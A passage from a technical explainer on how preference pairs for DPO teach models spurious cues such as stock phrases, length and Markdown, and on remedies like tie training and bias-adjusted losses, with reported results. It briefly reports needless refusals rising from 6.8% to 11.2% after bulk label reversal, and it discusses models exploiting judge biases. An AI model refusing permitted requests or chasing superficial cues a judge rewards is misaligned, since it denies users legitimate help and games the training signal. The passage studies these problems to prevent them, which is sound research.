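In the OLMo 2 experiment, however, reversing labels in bulk lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised the rate of needless refusals from 6.8% to 11.2%. Reversing random labels did about as much damage, so the harm seems to come from reversing so many labels rather than from the choice of pairs.

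Several of the highest-ranked pairs also had labels that were open to dispute, because they involved crude comedy or mockery and developers could reasonably disagree about whether to refuse. The developer has to decide whether the model should refuse such requests before anyone can say whether a label is wrong.

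## How to build pairs that do not reward the cue

A cue is harmless in preference pairs if it does not help predict which answer is the chosen one. Curci and colleagues consider a dataset clean if someone guessing from the cue alone would be right half the time. The cue can still appear, as long as it is equally common in chosen and rejected answers. In the museum example, where every correction opens with "To be precise", the developer could delete the phrase or make sure that rejected answers contain it just as often.

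### Correction edits

The reviser's habits become cues because only the chosen answer has been revised. One remedy is to revise the rejected answer too. The developer asks the reviser for two versions of the model's answer, one that corrects the mistake and one that rewrites the text but keeps the mistake, and pairs them. If the reviser opens both with "To be precise", the phrase no longer distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one. Because both answers begin with the same tokens, the log-probability terms for that phrase also cancel exactly in the DPO loss.

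Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use the same idea to measure how attributes such as sentiment affect a reward model's score. When they had a language model rewrite answers to change one attribute, it changed other things too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always fixed typos, whichever way it was changing the sentiment. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of fixing typos. So they have the model rewrite the rewrite back to the original sentiment, then compare the two rewritten versions, neither of which has typos. They prove that this gives the right answer on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward adds to the effects of everything else.

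That evidence is about measuring reward models. No published experiment seems to have used DPO to train a model on pairs where both answers had gone through the reviser, and the condition about direction could easily fail with such pairs. For example, a reviser might write "To be precise" only when it has something to correct. The rejected answer would also be less on-policy, because it would combine the model's mistake with the reviser's wording.

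Another option is to edit in both directions. The reviser corrects flawed answers for half of the prompts and adds mistakes to good answers for the rest, so an edited answer is as likely to be rejected as chosen. Suppose the phrase appears in 90% of edited answers and in no others. If all the edits are corrections, picking the answer with the phrase, and guessing when neither has it, finds the chosen answer 95% of the time. With an even split, this falls to 50%. An uneven split still helps. With 60% corrections and 40% damaged answers, the figure is 59%, and in the log-linear theory the phrase gets a fifth of the weight it would get from corrections alone.

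Revising some answers to improve them and others to damage them works only if the reviser leaves the same stylistic traces in both cases. If it adds a closing summary when it improves an answer and a clumsy transition when it damages one, the pairs contain two cues instead of one. *VaPR* (2025), which covers models that answer questions about images, makes its rejected answers by targeted editing. They are closer to the chosen answers in length and wording than those in comparable datasets, even when the answers are more than 100 tokens long. But only the rejected answers are edited, so any habit of the editor still distinguishes them from the chosen ones.

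The easiest fix is to delete stock openings once a word count has revealed them, but careless deletion can create a new cue. If a script removes "To be precise," and leaves "the leaflet doesn't give Sunday hours", every chosen answer now starts with a lower-case letter, which marks it as clearly as the phrase did. Running the surface classifier again after each clean-up would catch this.

The case for two-way edits, stripped openings, and rewriting both answers is inferred from how the loss works, not from training results.

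### Sampled answers

With sampled answers, the cue comes from the judge, and the developer can limit the judge's influence by pairing answers of similar length and format. Some developers already filter for length. Ettinger and colleagues noticed that the larger model's answers in Olmo 3's delta learning pairs were longer, so for chat and multi-turn conversations they limited the difference between the two answers to 100 tokens. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a limit on the ratio of their lengths instead.

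Limits like these control the size of the difference but not its direction. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer in every pair, all the pairs pass Olmo 3's filter, but length still predicts every label.

The developer could then drop pairs until the longer answer is the chosen one exactly half the time, which would meet Curci and colleagues' standard. But if longer answers really do tend to be better, the log-linear theory predicts that training on a balanced dataset will give length a negative weight, and the model will learn to write less than it should. Matching the lengths within each pair avoids this problem, because a pair of equally long answers contains no information about length.

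To match the answers in a pair, the developer can sort each prompt's samples by format and rough length, then take the best and worst within one group. This narrows the gap in quality. The best and worst of five samples are about 2.3 standard deviations apart, but if only three share a format, the expected gap falls to 1.7. Drawing a few more samples makes up for it. Selecting pairs by DCRM, which favours answers with similar wording, does the same thing less directly. The argument for matching also comes from the theory of cue weights, not from an experiment comparing matched with unmatched samples.

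### Twin prompts with opposite answers

The most informative prompts for teaching the preference boundary are nearly identical ones that call for opposite answers. In the museum example, the developer can keep the question and change one line of the leaflet:

| Leaflet | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has no Sunday hours | The leaflet doesn't give Sunday hours. | It closes at 4 pm. |
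| Says the museum closes at 4 pm on Sunday | It closes at 4 pm. | The leaflet doesn't give Sunday hours. |

The same two answers appear in both rows with their labels swapped. Any property of the answers alone, such as length, tone or an opening phrase, therefore favours the chosen answer in one row and the rejected answer in the other, so its average difference is zero. The core feature favours the chosen answer in both rows, so the average of its product with that property is also zero. In the log-linear theory, a cue gains weight through these two averages, so swapped pairs prevent such cues from gaining weight, even when nobody has noticed them.

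A model can still pick up cues from the prompt. If the developer makes the unanswerable leaflet by deleting a line from the opening hours, the model could learn to admit ignorance whenever a list looks incomplete. Deleting Monday's hours from the other leaflet would remove that cue. A bigger limitation is that swapping requires a small change to the prompt that reverses which answer is right. This is easy to arrange for questions about documents and for requests that are harmless in one context and dangerous in another, but much harder for essays. This reasoning is again theoretical, and a real network might not treat the swapped answers as symmetrically as in the theory.

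### Tie training

All of these methods are meant to keep the cue from predicting the label. Moya and colleagues propose *tie training*, which leaves the original pairs unchanged and adds ties to train the model not to favor or avoid the cue. A tie is a pair of equally good answers, such as "The leaflet doesn't give Sunday hours" with and without "To be precise". The developer randomly marks one answer in each tie as chosen, mixes the ties with the ordinary pairs and runs DPO as usual.

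#### Why the labels are random

Random labels look like noise, but they don't cancel out. Write $m$ for the model's margin in favour of the version with the phrase. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Suppose the model has already learned a margin of 2. When the label agrees with the model, the gradient weight is 0.12. When it disagrees, the weight is 0.88, so the push against the phrase is about seven times as strong as the push towards it. Training wears the margin down until the model has no preference.

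If the developer always marked the version without the phrase as chosen, training would go beyond removing the model's preference for the phrase and teach the model to avoid it.

#### The two-feature calculation with ties

Moya and colleagues' equilibrium equation for a mixture, where a share $\alpha$ of the pairs are ordinary ones, is

$$\big(\alpha\,\Sigma + (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\big)\,\tilde\theta = \tfrac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\mu$$

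In the earlier calculation, the cue ended up with a weight of 0.67 and the core feature with 0.28. Now let half of the data be ties. The core feature never differs in a tie, so its entries in the equations halve. The average differences halve too, because random labels give the cue an average difference of zero. The cue's own entry stays at 1, since the cue differs in every pair of either kind:

$$0.5\,v_c + 0.24\,v_s = 0.3$$
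$$0.24\,v_c + v_s = 0.4$$

The solution is $v_c \approx 0.46$ and $v_s \approx 0.29$. The core feature now has more weight than the cue, so the model follows the core feature whenever the two disagree. In this example, the switch happens once ties make up about a third of the data.

The rise in the core feature's weight comes partly from the straight-line approximation. At the exact minimum of the loss, the core feature's contribution to the margin falls slightly when the developer adds the ties, from 1.39 to 1.17, while the cue's falls from 2.20 to 0.68. In both the approximate and exact solutions, the cue counts for more than the core feature before the ties are added and for less afterward.

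The model with ties ranks 80% of ordinary pairs correctly regardless of the cue, while the model without ties ranks 90% correctly as long as the cue predicts the preferred answer as it did in training. Accuracy is lower with ties in that case because the model no longer uses any real information the cue carried.

#### Choosing hotels

Moya and colleagues tested ties on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to pick the better of two hotels from written descriptions. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined a hotel's true value. Seven other details, including the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, correlated almost perfectly with that value in the training data but had no effect on it.

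For the ties, they picked pairs of hotels with nearly equal value, gave one hotel the most impressive details and the other the least impressive, and labelled the pair at random. Ties made up 30% of the mixture, on top of 5,000 ordinary pairs. The table shows how often each model picked the better hotel:

| The seven details in the test | Ordinary pairs only | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Track value, as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
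| Unrelated to value | 74.00% | 82.85% |
| Point the wrong way | 64.20% | 86.70% |

Unlike in the two-feature calculation, the model did no worse on ordinary tests, probably because value alone determined the labels, so the core features were enough to predict the choices without the cue.

In a separate run that varied the proportion of ties, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% without ties to 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data and 86.4% when they made up 50%. About half of the gain therefore came from the first 10%. More data alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers added the same number of near-equal pairs but let the seven details follow the hotels' value, accuracy on the reversed test reached only 76.9%.

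This setting is favourable because the program that generated the hotels knew each one's true value and could produce ties on demand. The model also only had to choose between two options, so the result doesn't show that ties would stop a model from writing "To be precise".

### Recognising equal quality

Outside a simulation, someone has to judge whether two answers are equally good. Small errors in that judgment are tolerable. In a linear simulation, Moya and colleagues used near-ties whose core features differed slightly, and the cue's weight still shrank almost as the theory predicts. Errors that correlate with the cue are more serious.

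The judge from the discussion of best-versus-worst sampling scores an answer as its quality plus half the amount of the cue. If it gives two answers the same score and one has one more unit of the cue, that answer must be half a unit lower in quality. Labelling such ties at random then trains the model to score a better answer the same as a worse one with more of the cue. In the linear theory, these ties pull the cue's weight towards half the core feature's weight, which is the judge's own bias. Training on ties can remove any reliance on the cue beyond that, but it can't make the model less biased than the judge used to pick the ties.

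If the developer knows the cue, they can create a tied pair by editing an answer, without a judge. Deleting a phrase or turning a bulleted list into sentences almost guarantees a tie, though the list may have made the answer easier to read. If the developer only suspects a cue, Moya and colleagues suggest editing along several likely dimensions, such as verbosity, style and formatting.

When the cue is unknown, one suggestion is to pair two answers borrowed from other prompts and label them a tie. For example, two recipes are equally useless as answers to a question about museum hours, however much they differ in style. A tie reduces the preference for a cue only if its two answers differ on that cue, so a varied collection of ties matters more than a large one.

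#### The same idea for reward models

Neutral pairs have also helped to reduce the reward model's own bias toward superficial cues. Moya and colleagues describe RRM, a 2025 method for training robust reward models, as adding pairs in which neither answer is better. These pairs get a soft label, so the reward model should assign each answer a 50% chance of winning. The loss is the same as the average over random labels, so the effect should be similar to labeling the pairs at random. RRM doesn't need a list of suspected cues.

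A later method, by Kim and colleagues (2025), makes counterfactual pairs specifically to counter length bias. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues point out that both methods keep many of the added pairs even after filtering, which slows training. A cleaner reward model helps with best-versus-worst sampling but not with a reviser's stock phrases.

### Choosing the most useful ties

*Selective Tie Learning*, from October 2026, studies how to get the same benefit from fewer ties. The training signal from a tie is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the model's margin between the two answers, so a tie provides no signal if the model already treats the answers as equal.

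The selection rule follows from this:

1. Train a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs alone.
2. Make a large pool of candidate ties by taking preferred answers and changing only their cues.
3. Compute the trained model's margin on every candidate, and keep the ones with the largest margins in either direction.
4. Start again from the original model and train on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

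A large margin isn't a perfect guide. Reducing the model's reliance on one cue can increase its reliance on another, so a few ties make the model rely on cues more. Moya and colleagues derive a more exact score that accounts for this, but it requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature, while margins only require running the model. They also prove that, if the cue differences in the pool follow a particular normal distribution, ranking by margin gives the largest expected reduction in cue reliance of any rule that uses margins alone.

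They tested the rule on the hotel task and on a new one. In the new task, the safer of two answers to a prompt was always the chosen one, and it usually contained more of a particular emoji. The candidate ties paired a safe answer with a copy that had no emojis. These are the accuracies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 500 ties, on tests where the cues pointed the wrong way:

| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest margins |
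|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Even 750 randomly chosen ties did worse than 300 deliberately selected ones on the hotel task and 500 on the emoji task. The more exact score was no better than the simple margin on either task. The advantage of deliberate selection necessarily shrank as the number of selected ties approached the whole pool.

The rule has a risk that these tests were unlikely to expose, because the researchers could change the cues with little or no effect on the content. In a messier pool, some candidates won't be ties. An edit that was supposed to change only the tone might have deleted an important fact, and a good model would then favour the original by a large margin. Selecting by margin would pick out these mistakes, and the random labels would teach the model that the fact doesn't matter. A developer who uses the rule should have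 someone check the selected ties, which is much less work than checking the whole pool.

### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

Some datasets already contain ties, where both answers are equally correct, but label one answer as worse. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), Yamamoto and Kawahara trained models on new documents and then used DPO to help them recall the contents. In each pair, the chosen answer was a reference answer in a fixed template and the rejected one was the model's own attempt. For one dataset, about two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones only in length, layout and wording. Ordinary DPO made the model less likely to produce those correct answers.

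Correction edits carry the same risk whenever the reviser has nothing to correct and merely rephrases.

Their solution is to reverse these pairs. A judge model compares the facts in the two answers and ignores the style. Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the rejected answer is factually wrong, and $m$ the usual margin. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(m) \quad \text{if the rejected answer is wrong,}$$
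$$-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\log\sigma(-m) \quad \text{if only the style differs}$$

The weight $p/(1-p)$ makes the two groups pull equally hard on style. Suppose that in two of five pairs the rejected answer is wrong, and the other three differ only in style. Ordinary DPO pushes towards the reference style five times and towards the facts twice. Here $p = 0.4$, so the weight on each reversed pair is two-thirds. The push on style becomes

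$$2 - 3\times\tfrac23 = 0$$

and both pushes towards the facts remain. Simply dropping the style-only pairs would leave two pushes towards the style in place.

The cancellation is exact only at the first update, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. A constant difference is plausible when every chosen answer follows one template and one model writes every rejected answer, but it would be a poor assumption for UltraFeedback. Random labels don't require a constant difference, but they only shrink the cue's weight, whereas reversal cancels the average difference that produces that weight. Yamamoto and Kawahara didn't test random labels on the same pairs, so it isn't clear which method works better in practice.

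Reversal can also overcorrect if training continues for long. In another version of the two-feature calculation, half of the pairs differ only in the cue, which is as common in their chosen answers as in their rejected ones. After reversal, the cue's average difference is zero, but the cue still overlaps with the core feature in the ordinary pairs. At equilibrium, the core feature's weight is 0.68 and the cue's is −0.16, so the model has learned to avoid the cue slightly. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that their method doesn't address this overlap and rely on a small training budget to keep the model near its starting point.

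#### Results

One test used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories, which the model had to answer from memory. The scores are for each method's best checkpoint:

| Training after the documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.21% |
| DPO, with the original paper's learning rate | 52.77% |
| DPO, with the style-only pairs removed | 56.45% |
| SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from both answers | 57.32% |
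| Style-debiased DPO | 59.17% |

By the end of training, style-debiased DPO's score had fallen to 57.98%. The method's best checkpoints averaged 58.55% over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so its lead over SamPO could be due to chance.

The results are more convincing on AToKE, a benchmark of questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. Without preference training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 88.5% of the questions correctly. Ordinary DPO lowered that to 73.8%, while style-debiased DPO raised it to 98.2%. About 85% of the pairs differed only in style, which explains why ordinary DPO lowered accuracy so much. Two models from other families showed the same pattern, though all the AToKE figures come from a single seed.

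The method depends heavily on what the judge is given. GPT-5 mini marked about 11% of the rejected answers to QuALITY's multiple-choice practice questions as wrong when it was given only the question and the two answers. It marked about 33% as wrong when it was also given the story and stricter instructions.

Reversal also created a new problem. In early runs, the model could no longer end its answers and repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit. This happened because every chosen answer ended with a short final line and an end-of-text token, and reversing most of the pairs made that ending less likely. Yamamoto and Kawahara largely fixed the problem by leaving the end-of-text token out of the loss, but 2.8% of the best checkpoint's answers and 14% of the final checkpoint's still ran to the limit.

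### Accounting for the cue in the loss

A developer who can measure a cue can also correct for it in the loss and leave the pairs unchanged. Length-regularised DPO (R-DPO), which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, charges a fixed price $\alpha$ for every token. Writing $|y|$ for the number of tokens in an answer, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

When the chosen answer is longer, the extra length term already accounts for part of the judge's choice, so the model learns less from that pair than from one where the judge chose an answer despite its being shorter.

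The length penalty $\alpha$ is hard to set. If the two answers differ by 200 tokens and $\alpha = 0.005$, a pair whose chosen answer is shorter counts 2.7 times as much at the start of training as one whose chosen answer is longer. At the published setting, $\alpha = 0.02$, it counts 55 times as much.

Ferrara and colleagues compared R-DPO with their own method, bias-adjusted DPO, which learns the size of the correction from the judges' votes. The loss has the same form, with a learned number $\theta$ in place of the fixed price:

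$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \theta\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if an answer has the attribute that the developer wants to discount and 0 if not. For length, they counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on the human judgments in MultiPref. The last column is the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs that differ in length minus its accuracy on pairs that don't, so a figure near zero suggests that length no longer sways the model:

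| Method | Average answer (tokens) | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 289 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 311 | −4.0 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 |
| Bias-adjusted DPO | 341 | 1.9 |

R-DPO kept answers shortest, but its negative gap means the model had begun to favour short answers. SamPO made answers even longer than ordinary DPO did, but in Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment it cut them to just the word "Answer" and a letter. A method designed to neutralise length can therefore make answers longer or shorter, depending on the data.

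With the published length penalty of 0.02, R-DPO's answers collapsed to 138 tokens, and the share containing Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. Once length was penalized, the model seems to have turned to Markdown, the other cue that the judges favored. Ferrara and colleagues link this to the pattern named in the title of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), in which correcting one bias redirects the pressure to another.

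Bias-adjusted DPO corrects only for attributes that the developer declares. On the answers signed with first names, when the developer declared both gender and race, it removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO had caused. When the developer declared only one, the other bias stayed in the model and the correction for the declared one was incomplete.

### Keeping the style that the developer wants

Ties and bias-adjusted DPO, as normally run, preserve the reference model's habits. If training leaves the implicit reward of bold text at zero, DPO does not change how likely an answer with bold text is relative to the same answer without it, so a model that already put everything in bold will keep doing so. To change the habit with bias-adjusted DPO, the developer can set a target rate, such as bold text in half of all answers, and search for the offset that produces it.

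With ordinary pairs, the developer can do the same by treating the style as a core feature. This means labelling plain answers as chosen where plain text is wanted, and making sure the two answers in a tie never differ in formatting. A legal assistant's precise tone would need the same protection. Style-debiased DPO is a poor fit for such a developer, because its judge ignores style and its reversed pairs cancel the wanted parts of the style along with the unwanted ones.
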